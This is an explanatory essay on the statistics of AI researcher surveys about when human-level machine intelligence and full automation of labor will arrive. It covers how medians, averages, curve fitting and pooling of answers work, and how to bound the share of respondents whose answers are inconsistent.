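A low response rate makes it less certain that the results apply to AI researchers in general. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers shows that the version of the question made a large difference to how the people who took part answered. It might affect industry researchers less, for instance if they work on automating particular jobs and have already estimated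 when the last one will be automated, or it might affect them more. To find out, the team would need more of them to respond, or it could compare the gap among the industry researchers who did respond with the gap among other respondents.

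## How averaging and pooling affect apparent contradictions

Published survey results combine hundreds of answers. Under some coherence rules, but not others, the combined figures can look contradictory even if every respondent was consistent.

### Totals and order

Suppose three friends each estimate every candidate's chance of winning a three-candidate election. Only one candidate can win, so each friend's three estimates have to add up to 100%.

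| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Bea | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Carl | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Someone who saw only the medians might think the friends had overlooked that somebody has to win. The averages don't have this problem, because they total 100% if each person's answers do.

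The same thing happens in real surveys. Grace and colleagues quote the medians from a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers rated the likely effects of HLMI. The medians were 20% for extremely good, 27% for good, 16% for neutral, 10% for bad and 2% for extremely bad. These five outcomes cover every possibility, but the medians total 75%. This shortfall is not evidence that any researcher's own answers totaled less than 100%.

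In ESPAI, the contradictions involve one answer being higher than another when it shouldn't be, and medians can't create these if the same people answer both questions consistently. Suppose 101 people answer both the question about loss of control and the one about AI advances in general, and nobody gives a higher number for loss of control. If the median for AI advances in general is 5%, at least 51 people answered 5% or less. Those people must also have answered 5% or less for loss of control, so its median can't be above 5%. The same reasoning works for any other quantile, such as the 25th percentile. Averages can't create these contradictions either, because lowering some of the numbers in a list can't raise their average.

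The proof also covers rules that allow a limited gap between the two dates. If nobody puts FAOL more than ten years after HLMI, the median date for FAOL can't be more than ten years after the median date for HLMI.

The proof requires the same people to answer both questions. With two random groups, chance differences between them could reverse the order, though the 2023 groups were large enough to make that unlikely for the extinction questions. The proof also requires the same statistic for both questions. In 2023, the general extinction question had an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Even if each person had given the same answer to the question about loss of control, comparing the average for one question with the median for the other would still have produced a roughly threefold difference.

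### From three answers to one date

The dates for HLMI and FAOL come from an average of fitted curves, so they involve more processing than the extinction probabilities. Suppose Sofia gets the fixed-probabilities wording and gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 100 years.

The gamma curve that the analysts fit to her three points gives the chance of arrival by year t as the area up to t under the function

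t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

scaled so that the total area is 1. The analysts can adjust only k, which controls the shape, and θ, which stretches the curve along the time axis. Two of Sofia's points are enough to fix both numbers, which leaves no freedom to match the third. A gamma curve through her 10% and 50% points reaches about 99% by year 100, although she said 90%.

The analysts therefore choose the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences from Sofia's three probabilities. That curve gives about 14% by year 5, 46% by year 20 and 95% by year 100, so it matches none of her answers.

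Fitting curves can make a coherent person look incoherent. Suppose Sofia also forecasts when machines will be able to wire a house, and says 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. At every probability, her date for HLMI is the same as her date for wiring or later, as the coherence rule requires. A gamma curve fits her answers about wiring to within about one percentage point. But at year 5, her fitted curves give HLMI a 14% chance and house wiring 10%, which breaks the rule. The raw answers are therefore better for checking whether an individual is coherent.

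In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and found some much worse fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which reduces the chance of it not happening by then from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

Adamczewski blames the use of squared differences, which treat a 10-point error near 100% as no worse than one near 50%. He recommends a measure called log loss. If p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's, the log loss for that point is

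−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

By this measure, raising a respondent's answer from 90% to 99.98% adds about 26 times as much to the penalty as raising an answer of 50% by the same number of percentage points. He estimates that squared differences produce extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

Averaging the curves year by year has a practical advantage, because it can include people who answered "never". One such person among the 774 who answered the FAOL question lowers the average curve by at most about 0.13 percentage points. The drawback is that the 50% date on an average curve is not the average of people's 50% dates. Suppose Noor puts the 50% date for both HLMI and FAOL 10 years away, and Piet puts both 50 years away. Their chances for year 30 could still differ between the two milestones:

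| Chance by year 30 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Noor | 95% | 60% |
| Piet | 30% | 5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 32.5% |

The average curve passes 50% before year 30 for HLMI and after year 30 for FAOL, even though each person gave the same 50% date for both. If HLMI implies FAOL, both people's probabilities for year 30 are incoherent, and averaging turns this incoherence into a gap between the 50% dates. If each person had given FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI in every year, the average curves would have done so too.

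### Does the gap survive other methods?

Poor curve fits and averaging could have distorted the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a person's points. He also tried log loss and other standard families of curves. None of this changed the average curves much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The raw answers support this. Respondents who saw the fixed-years wording gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between those averages reaches 50% after about 35 years, close to the 34 years that Grace and colleagues calculated from the fitted curves.

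Using the median of the curves instead of the average makes more difference. If 60 people give a 95% chance and 40 give 0%, the average is 57% but the median is 95%. Adamczewski found that the median curves start below the average curves and later overtake them, so they rise from low to high probabilities over a shorter period. He gives these dates for the original curves and for his own, which merges the answers on HLMI and FAOL:

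| Answers | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the published 2116, but the curve is so flat there that a difference of about three percentage points would explain the gap.

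The merged curve reaches 80% in 2103, before either of the original curves. The earlier date comes from using the median, which isn't affected by how low the most sceptical answers are. Merging can't explain it, because a mixture of two curves reaches 80% between their two dates. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether he takes the median of people's probabilities in each year or the median of their dates at each probability.

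He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%. He couldn't use this method for the main results because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can force the combined forecast to the same extreme.

The gap appears with every method he reports, as long as the two questions are kept separate. When he plotted HLMI and FAOL separately using flexible curves and medians, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones. This also means the effect in Noor and Piet's answers can't explain the gap, because a median curve reaches 50% at the median respondent's own 50% date.

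The gap appears even without any curves. Among people who got the fixed-probabilities wording, the median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those who got the fixed-years wording gave FAOL an average chance of 24.7% within 50 years, lower than the 34.7% others gave HLMI within 20 years.

The gap between the two curves widens at higher probability levels. On the original curves in Adamczewski's table, it is 20 years at the 20% level, 63 years at 50% and 733 years at 80%. The usual figure of 69 years describes only the middle of the curves.

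The effect of the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings also appears in the raw answers. For retail salespeople, the median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance of automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

### What a pooled figure means

A pooled figure combines answers to different versions of a question. For example, Grace and colleagues weighted the two timing wordings equally to get their headline date for HLMI, a 50% chance after 24 years, but one group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the other's after 34.

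Because the wording was random, the pooled forecast estimates what the team would get if it knew how everyone would answer each wording and averaged each person's two curves. This interpretation holds even if many people's two answers would contradict each other.

Pooled medians are harder to interpret. Suppose everyone would say 10% to one version of a question and 30% to the other. Each person's two answers would average 20%. But if 50 people get the first version and 51 get the second, the pooled median is 30%. If one of those 51 had got the first version instead, the pooled median would be 10%.

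Adamczewski's merged curve is a pooled median of this kind. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight. On the original curves, the chance by 2047 is 50% for HLMI and about 17% for FAOL. The pooled chance is therefore about 34% with equal weights, but it would be about 40% if every respondent counted once.

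Pooling can also create a misleading trend if the mix of questions changes. The average of all answers to the extinction questions fell from 18.2% in 2022 to 16.6% in 2023, but this doesn't show that researchers became less worried, because 2023 was the first year to include the version limited to the next 100 years, which had the lowest average. When the two versions asked in both years are weighted equally and the new one is left out, the average barely changes, from 18.1% to 17.8%.

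### Should there be a single headline date?

Adamczewski merges HLMI and FAOL because he thinks most people will remember only one date anyway. If researchers publish two dates, readers can choose the one that suits them. He looked at 20 works citing the survey's preprint, from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

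If those six had each picked a date by tossing a coin, the chance of all of them picking HLMI would have been 1 in 64. The sample is small, but the preference for HLMI is probably real. It doesn't have to be deliberate, since the paper presents HLMI first and far more people answered that question. The business press has also favored the HLMI date. For example, PYMNTS's headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives no date for occupations.

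The case against merging the forecasts is strongest if HLMI and FAOL are different events. The average would then be the date of neither event, just as averaging the dates when a bridge opens to pedestrians and to lorries gives the date of neither opening. Merging also hides the gap between the two forecasts, which is one of the most important findings about how far to trust them.

Merging also makes disagreement between researchers harder to measure. Adamczewski reports that the middle half of the merged forecasts for 2048 spans 1% to 60%. The merged answers could be far apart even if all researchers agreed about tasks and all agreed about occupations. He acknowledges that sensitivity to wording explains part of the range, and that a purist might call expert opinion unstable or undefined.

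Adamczewski replies that anyone who rejects pooling on principle should also reject the HLMI date of 2047, which pools answers to two wordings of the timing question. But those wordings ask about the same event, whereas it is disputed whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event, so people can accept one kind of pooling without the other. Until someone explains the gap, it is safer to report both dates and make clear that they come from different respondents. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in merging them and wants the separate results to remain available.

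Merging answers to different questions can also make a change of method look like a finding about expert opinion. The forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* presents an analysis that gives 2073, 26 years later than 2047. But the method hardly changes the 50% date for HLMI when applied to HLMI alone, so nearly all of the difference comes from adding the answers about occupations.

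In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts recommends Adamczewski's work. The organisation still appears to distinguish the two milestones, since Portfolio gives separate dates for them in the 2024 results.

### How to word a pooled result

A pooled claim is safest when it is also true of each version of the question. AI Impacts' claim that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk of extinction or something similar holds for every version, because none had a median below 5% in 2023. But the merged 50% date of 2073 doesn't match the forecast for either tasks or occupations.

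| Misleading wording | Better wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI researchers expect machines to do every task by 2047 but every job only by 2116." | "One group's forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047. A different group's gave a 50% chance for every occupation by 2116." | Nobody gave both forecasts. |
| "Half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047." | "The average forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047." | The average would be 50% if everyone said 50%, or if half said 0% and half said 100%. |
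| "Researchers put the 50% date for HLMI at 2047, however you ask them." | "The pooled 50% date is 2047. It was 2040 with one wording and 2057 with the other." | The pooled date hides a 17-year difference. |
| "The median expert gives full automation an 80% chance by 2103." | "A reanalysis that merges separate groups' answers about tasks and occupations gives an 80% chance by 2103." | Full automation was the subject of only one of the merged questions. |
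| "In 2024, 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe through loss of control." | "In 2024, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% risk in answer to one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment." | Only one of the three questions was about loss of control. |

Adamczewski suggests wording close to the misleading sentence about the median expert, though he writes "all tasks or occupations" and admits that no expert directly answered a question about 2103.

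*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls 2047 the survey's "median estimate" for HLMI. This is the median in the statistical sense, the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%, but many readers will assume it was the middle respondent's answer. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording, the median date for a 50% chance was 2043, while in the fixed-years group the median probability reached 50% only for 2063.

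## Calculating how many individuals must be inconsistent

The 50% dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL come from separate groups, so no researcher gave both. We can still calculate the smallest share of researchers whose two potential answers must conflict. It is about a third for HLMI and FAOL, and only a few percent for the questions on extinction.

### The formula and why it works

Suppose 85 of the 100 pupils in a school year own a bicycle and 50 own a scooter. Only 15 pupils have no bicycle, so at least 35 of the 50 scooter owners must also own a bicycle. Calculating this minimum requires only the two totals, not a list of who owns what.

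The same reasoning works for potential answers. Let H be the year a researcher would give for HLMI and F the year she would give for FAOL. If HLMI implies FAOL, F can't be later than H.

Now pick any year t. Some people would put HLMI at t or earlier. Each of them would put FAOL either by t as well or after t, and those who would put it after t break the rule. The first kind can't outnumber all the people who would put FAOL by t. So the share who break the rule is at least P(H ≤ t) − P(F ≤ t), where P(H ≤ t) means the share of people whose HLMI date is t or earlier. This is true for every t, so the best lower limit comes from the year with the widest gap:

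minimum share = largest value over t of [P(H ≤ t) − P(F ≤ t)]

Random assignment lets us use the formula, because we can estimate P(H ≤ t) for everyone from one group's answers and P(F ≤ t) for everyone from the other's.

In a small example, five people have HLMI dates 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 years away and FAOL dates 10, 20, 70, 100 and 200 years away, but we don't know which FAOL date belongs to whom. Four of the HLMI dates are within 50 years but only two of the FAOL dates are, so at least two of the five people break the rule. The table shows two ways to match the dates.

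| HLMI date (years away) | FAOL date if both lists keep the same order | FAOL date if as few people as possible break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 20 | 70 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 70 |
| People who break the rule | 5 | 2 |

The last column reaches the minimum exactly, and the same method always works. If the widest gap is k people, matching the k earliest HLMI dates with the k latest FAOL dates makes those k people break the rule. Matching the remaining dates in order, earliest with earliest, ensures that no one else does.

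None of the remaining pairs breaks the rule. In the tenth pair, for example, the HLMI date is number 10 + k in the full list, so at least 10 + k HLMI dates are no later than it. The gap is never wider than k, so at least ten FAOL dates, including the tenth, are also no later than it. The formula therefore gives the true minimum, which could be raised only with more information.

Mathematicians have known more general versions of this for decades. The rule about bicycles and scooters is one of the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. In *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965), Volker Strassen proved a theorem that covers the matching argument and much more complicated rules. The Makarov bounds, from 1981, apply to the size of the difference between two quantities when only their separate distributions are known.

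### Two medians are not enough

It is tempting to think that a wide gap between two medians must involve many people. But suppose 101 researchers have these potential answers:

- 50 of them would say 10 years for both HLMI and FAOL.
- Another 50 would say 100 years for both.
- One would say 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

The median is 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, as in the 2023 answers from people who got the fixed-probabilities wording, yet only one of the 101 researchers breaks the rule. In a survey of 10,001 people, the same medians could still occur with only one person breaking it. Medians alone therefore can't establish that more than one person is inconsistent, however far apart the medians are.

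This example requires a strange split, with only one person's answer between 10 and 100 years. An analyst needs to know more about how the answers are distributed to rule out such a split.

### At least 35% for HLMI and FAOL

Adamczewski published the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the raw answers. The 15th percentile is the answer that about 15% of people are at or below. These are the figures for people who got the fixed-probabilities wording, in years from 2023:

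| Chance of the milestone | HLMI: 15th percentile, median, 85th percentile | FAOL: 15th percentile, median, 85th percentile | Guaranteed minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2, 5, 20 | 10, 40, 100 | 35% |
| 50% | 7, 20, 50 | 20, 70, 200 | 35% |
| 90% | 15, 50, 100 | 35, 100, 500 | 0% |

For the 50% dates, we can set t = 50 years. At least 85% of the HLMI answers are 50 years or less. The median for FAOL is 70, so at most half of the FAOL answers can be 50 years or less. The difference is 35 percentage points, so at least 35% of researchers would give FAOL a later date than HLMI.

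They would also put FAOL much later than HLMI. At least 85% would put HLMI within 50 years, and at least 50% would put FAOL 70 or more years away, so at least 35% (85% + 50% − 100%) would do both. All of those people would put FAOL at least 20 years after HLMI. Even if it is reasonable for FAOL to come a decade after HLMI, the answers of that 35% still need explaining.

The table is not enough to calculate the gap at t = 20. Half of the HLMI answers are 20 years or less and the 15th percentile for FAOL is 20, so the gap would also be 35% if only 15% of the FAOL answers were 20 years or less. But many people in the FAOL group may have answered exactly 20, because people like round numbers. The share at or below 20 could then be far above 15%, perhaps nearly 50%, leaving little or no gap. The calculation at t = 50 avoids this problem because 50 lies strictly between two of the published FAOL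 figures.

The last row has a zero because the HLMI group's 85th percentile and the FAOL group's median are both exactly 100 years. If enough people in the FAOL group said exactly 100, the two groups could have the same share of answers at 100 or below. The actual gap may well be large, but these figures are also consistent with no gap.

With only the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles, the formula can only give 0%, 35% or 70%, so the fact that 35% appears twice is not very informative. The second row also does not independently confirm the first, because the same people gave both the 10% and 50% dates.

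#### How many could it be at most?

These figures are also compatible with nearly everyone breaking the rule. If people ranked in the same order, from earliest to latest, on both questions, someone who would say 7 years for HLMI would say about 20 for FAOL. Likewise, an HLMI answer of 20 years would go with a FAOL answer of about 70, and 50 with about 200.

The real share is probably well above the minimum, though this is only an argument from plausibility. The matching that produces the minimum pairs the latest FAOL dates with the earliest HLMI dates. That combination would be odd, since a researcher who expects fast progress on tasks will usually expect fairly fast progress on occupations too. The more closely the two opinions go together, the more people have to break the rule to produce the same two sets of answers.

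#### How much could luck have changed the result?

The 35% describes the people who took part, and different random groups would have given a slightly different figure. About half of the answers, 857 for HLMI and 387 for FAOL, should come from the fixed-probabilities wording. The standard error of the gap at 50 years is then:

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 857 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 387) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, 5 to 6 points either way. A cautious estimate is that at least three in ten researchers would break the rule.

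Checking the gap at every year in the public answers, instead of only at the published percentiles, gives a sharper figure. In this sample the widest gap is at least 35%, and it may be a good deal more. But choosing the widest gap favors years in which chance made the gap wider. With groups of 857 and 387, the widest gap would average nearly 4 points even if the two questions had the same true distribution of answers and nobody rounded. An analyst who reports the sharper figure should allow for this.

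### Checking the result with the other wording

The researchers who got the fixed-years wording are a separate half of the sample, so their answers provide a separate test. They gave probabilities instead of dates, which reverses the direction of the rule. If HLMI implies FAOL, a consistent researcher's probability for FAOL by a given year can't be lower than her probability for HLMI by that year.

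| Years from 2023 | HLMI: 15th percentile, median, 85th percentile | HLMI average | FAOL: 15th percentile, median, 85th percentile | FAOL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0%, 10%, 50% | 18.3% | 0%, 0%, 10% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 4%, 30%, 75% | 34.7% | 0%, 2%, 30% | 12.3% |
| 40 for HLMI, 50 for FAOL | 10%, 50%, 95% | 54.6% | 0%, 10%, 60% | 24.7% |

For the 20-year question, at least half of the FAOL answers are 2% or lower, but at most 15% of the HLMI answers are, so the minimum share is again at least 35%. For the other two rows, the published percentiles can't establish a minimum above zero because of ties at 0%, 10% and other round numbers.

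The averages provide a second lower limit, which ties can't remove. Probabilities run from 0% to 100%, so HLMI minus FAOL is at most 100 points for anyone who breaks the rule, and zero or less for everyone else. At 20 years the averages differ by 22.4 points, so at least 22.4% of people must break the rule.

In the last row of the table, the averages differ by about 30 points, so at least 30% of people would give HLMI within 40 years a higher chance than FAOL within 50 years. The gap understates the inconsistency, because FAOL had ten more years to happen. Sampling error is at most about 6 points either way, even if the answers were as spread out as possible.

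The shortcut with averages fails for dates because they have no upper limit. In the fixed-probabilities group, a few answers of "never" raise the average time until a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years.

### A much smaller minimum for extinction

The formula also works for the rule that loss of control can't be more probable than disaster from AI advances in general, if a probability replaces the year t. For example, with a probability of 10%, the formula is the share of people who gave at least 10% for loss of control minus the share who gave at least 10% for AI advances in general.

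Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents answering 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions of the question. The loss-of-control question had the highest share, 51.4%. The general question had a median answer of 5%, so at most half of its answers were 10% or higher. Its share is therefore between 41.2% and 50%, and the gap between the two questions is between about 1 and 10 percentage points.

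Even a gap of 10 points would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points, and a gap of 1 point would be indistinguishable from chance.

The averages narrow this down a little. They differ by 3.2 points, so at least 3.2% of people must break the rule. Allowing for sampling error, the minimum is between about 1% and 5.5%. In a survey of 2,778 people, 3.2% is about 90 researchers, compared with about 970 for the 35% minimum on HLMI and FAOL.

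The published answers could therefore have come from a population in which more than 95% of researchers are fully consistent about extinction, or from one in which most are not. The minimum share of researchers who must be inconsistent is about ten times as high for HLMI and FAOL, but the consistency rule used there is much easier to dispute than the one for extinction.

### When the two questions ask for the same thing

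The two timing wordings describe the same event, so a researcher's answers to them have to match. Neither may be higher than the other. The formula for this stricter rule compares how often each answer occurs. Suppose two equivalent questions produced these results:

| Answer | First version | Second version | Most people who could give this answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
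| 5% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Only 20% of people say 0% to the first version, so at most 20% can say it to both. The same limit applies to the other two answers. At most 60% of people can be consistent, and at least 40% would have to change their answer. Statisticians call this minimum the total variation distance between the two sets of answers. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of people who give answer x to each version, it equals:

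½ × the sum over all answers of |p(x) − q(x)|

In this example, at least two people in five would answer the two versions differently, even though both versions have a median and an average of 5%. A reader who compared only those figures would conclude that the wording made no difference.

The formula can overstate inconsistency when answers are precise. For example, 300 people could each give a different number to the nearest tenth of a percent. The two groups would then have no answers in common, and the formula would give 100% even if the wording had no effect. An analyst can avoid this by first sorting the answers into a few broad ranges. That may hide some real inconsistency, but it prevents tiny differences and chance from counting as contradictions.

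#### Retail salespeople

The forecasts for retail salespeople show how to compare dates with probabilities. A person who says that the chance of automation reaches 50% in 2043 or earlier has implied that the chance by 2043 is at least 50%. So each answer, in either wording, shows whether the person gives automation by 2043 at least a 50% chance.

In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of the answers count as a yes. In the fixed-years group, the median answer for 2043 was exactly 50%. If hardly anyone had said exactly 50%, about half of that group would count as a yes, and at least about 35% of people would have to be inconsistent.

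But 50% is one of the most common answers to any question about probability, and everyone who gave it counts as a yes. In Adamczewski's figures, the middle half of the answers for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%, so about a quarter of people said 30% or less, and at most about 75% can count as a yes. The minimum share of people who must be inconsistent is therefore between 10% and 35%. The margin of error at the lower end is between 5 and 6 points, so even 10% is unlikely to be due to chance.

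The same method can't establish a minimum number of inconsistent individuals for HLMI. Combining three dates (10, 20 and 40 years after the survey) with three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) gives nine possible yes-or-no questions. For each, the two groups could have the same share of yeses, given the published percentiles. The gap between the two wordings' averaged curves means there must be some inconsistency, but only the individual answers could show how much.

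#### Percentages and odds

Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger difference in their experiment with college graduates. When 912 graduates gave the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 2%. When people from the same sample saw the examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

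For extinction from any cause, the medians were 5% and 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post about one of the institute's later surveys, cites this 750,000-fold drop as proof that the way a question is presented can bias the answers. One of the later survey's authors replied that the post confused the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities with the effect of a question's wording.

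Karger says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the figures could be too high or too low.

We can infer almost nothing about individuals from these medians. Just under half of the people could have said 1 in 30 million or less in both formats, and just under half could have said 2% or more in both. One person in the middle who changed from 2% to 1 in 30 million would then move the median by a factor of 600,000. This is hard to believe, but ruling it out requires the full spread of answers. If the team can match people across the two surveys, it can count how many changed their answers.

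Requiring the two answers to be equal would also unfairly count some respondents as inconsistent. Someone who says 0% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 30 million when asked for odds has probably rounded. For such small numbers, it makes more sense to count only people whose answers differ by a larger margin, for example more than a factor of ten. Others may have learned something from the examples. A person who has never thought about how unlikely it is to be killed by lightning may decide that 2% was too high, and it isn't incoherent to change an answer after getting new information.

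AI researchers might be less sensitive to the format than college graduates. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the study's experts because most of them already had considered views on the subject. That sounds reasonable, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change researchers' answers by a factor of 600.

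### When breaking the rule counts as incoherence

The 35% minimum applies to potential answers, so it doesn't mean that 35% of researchers have ever stated two conflicting dates or would do so if they saw both questions together. Whether the two dates conflict also depends on how researchers interpret the questions.

Adamczewski thinks that HLMI and FAOL should in principle get the same forecast. That rule is stricter than the one behind the 35%, because a researcher who put FAOL earlier than HLMI would also break it. The author who replied to the forum post disagrees, writing that the equivalence of tasks and occupations is "reasonably disputed".

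Some researchers may have a coherent reason to place FAOL at least 20 years after HLMI. For example, they may take "task" to mean something narrow, or expect a disaster that they had to ignore when answering the HLMI question. The minimum share of incoherent researchers is 35% minus the share who have such a reason. If 20% of researchers have one, at least 15% are incoherent, and if 35% or more have one, it is possible that nobody is.

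## Answers from the same person within the AI researcher surveys

Some coherence rules connect ESPAI questions that the same person answered, so an analyst can check them by comparing that person's answers directly instead of calculating how many people must be inconsistent. The simplest rule is that the chance of having reached a milestone can't fall as the years pass, and Grace and colleagues report how many people broke it. They don't report counts for the other rules, and neither do AI Impacts' pages on the 2022 and 2023 rounds or Adamczewski's reanalysis. Anyone can test those rules on the public answers, and for one of them, the published percentages already give a minimum for how many people broke it.

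### Probabilities that fall over time

In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 respondents, about 7%, gave at least one set of answers in which a milestone became less likely to have happened as more time passed. For example, a researcher with the fixed-years wording might give a milestone a 50% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 20% within 50. This is impossible, because the next 20 years include the next 10. A researcher with the fixed-probabilities wording can make the same mistake by putting the 10% date 30 years away and the 50% date 20 years away.

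Grace and colleagues don't say how the 196 divide between the two wordings. The mistake seems easier to make with fixed years, and if all 196 had that wording, they would be about 14% of the people given fixed years. But each respondent answered about six timing questions on average, so if slips happened at random, a slip on roughly one question in 40 would produce that 14%.

A falling set of answers may come from misreading the question rather than from a strange belief about AI. The researcher who wrote 50%, 30% and 20% may have thought the question was about separate periods, with a 50% chance in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 20% in the thirty after that. Her numbers add up to 100%, as they should if she is sure the milestone will arrive within 50 years. The correct way to express that view is 50%, 80% and 100%. As Adamczewski points out, respondents typed numbers into text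 fields and never saw the curve that the analysts later drew through them, so she had no graph on which to notice that her probabilities fell.

The team removed every falling set. If a person had given one, the team also removed any of that person's other fixed-years sets that added up to 100%, even if the numbers rose. AI Impacts explains in its notes on the 2022 round that such a set suggests the person was still misreading the question. If the same researcher wrote 20%, 30% and 50% for another milestone, she probably meant 20%, 50% and 100%. Taken literally, her answers would put the 50% date 50 years away instead of 20.

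Answers that add up to 100% are weak evidence that someone misread the question, unless the same person also gave a set of answers in which the probabilities fall for later years. For HLMI, the three average answers in the fixed-years wording add up to about 108%, so someone who understood the question could easily write 10%, 30% and 60%. The team was therefore right to look for a second sign of misreading, but anyone who misread every question and happened to give only rising numbers is still in the data. Such people would make the fixed-years forecasts too late. The fixed-years wording does give later forecasts than the other timing wording, and that difference is unexplained.

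Not everyone in the fixed-years group can have been dividing up 100%, though. In Adamczewski's figures for retail salespeople, at least half of the group gave 90% or more for 50 years ahead, and at least three quarters gave 30% or more for 20 years ahead. At least a quarter must have done both, and their two answers add up to at least 120%.

Grace and colleagues found that only 7 of the 196 people gave sets of answers adding up to 100%. Unless they made that count after removing the falling sets, dividing up 100% explains few of the cases. A similar misreading could explain more. Someone who thought of separate periods but kept back 40% for "never" might write 30%, 20% and 10%. Other people may have typed carelessly. The 7% is the share of people who gave impossible answers, and nobody knows how many of them would have defended those answers if the team had pointed out the problem.

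Falling probabilities for HLMI are not always a mistake. The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire asks how likely it is that HLMI "exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years, while its questions about occupations ask what will happen "within the next" 10, 20 and 50. Someone who expected HLMI to arrive and later disappear could therefore give falling probabilities for HLMI. This can't account for many cases, because the question rules out major disruption to science, and HLMI would have to disappear without causing or resulting from any.

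Removing impossible answers makes sense for forecasting AI, but it is a problem for measuring how consistent the researchers are, because the published averages and curves leave out the plainest cases of inconsistency. The public file for 2023 contains the cleaned answers, so outsiders can't use it to recount the 196 or find out which milestones drew the most impossible answers.

### Two years and thirty years after HLMI

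The same rule applies to forecasts of what happens after HLMI. About 300 people gave the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI and within thirty years. Another group of about 280 gave the chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions within the same periods. In 2023 the medians were 20% for two years and 80% for thirty years on the first question, and 10% and 60% on the second.

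A respondent's probability for thirty years should not be lower than their probability for two years. The medians are in the right order, but a few dozen people could have reversed their answers without changing that. Grace and colleagues describe removing falling probabilities only from questions that come in the two timing wordings. These questions don't, so the public file may still contain some reversed pairs.

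An analyst should also count the pairs of answers that add up to exactly 100%. The medians did so in 2016, 2022 and 2023, at 20% and 80% each time. This may well be a coincidence, since both are popular round numbers and the two medians needn't come from the same people. But a respondent who took "within thirty years" to exclude the first two years might have divided 100% between the two periods. Her answers of 20% and 80% would then mean that a speed-up within thirty years was certain.

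### Full automation of labor and the occupations it includes

Everyone who forecast FAOL had just forecast the automation of five occupations, four set by the survey and one they chose themselves. FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, so its date can't be earlier than the date for any of the five. This rule is much firmer than the one connecting HLMI and FAOL, because the AI Impacts questions about occupations and FAOL use the same definition of automation and the same years or probabilities. Neither set of questions includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed.

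Marco, the invented researcher in the FAOL group, can show how the test works. Suppose he got the fixed-probabilities wording and chose psychotherapist as one of the last occupations to become automatable. These are his invented answers, in years from the survey:

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 10 | 20 |
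| Surgeon | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| AI researcher | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Psychotherapist | 20 | 50 | 100 |
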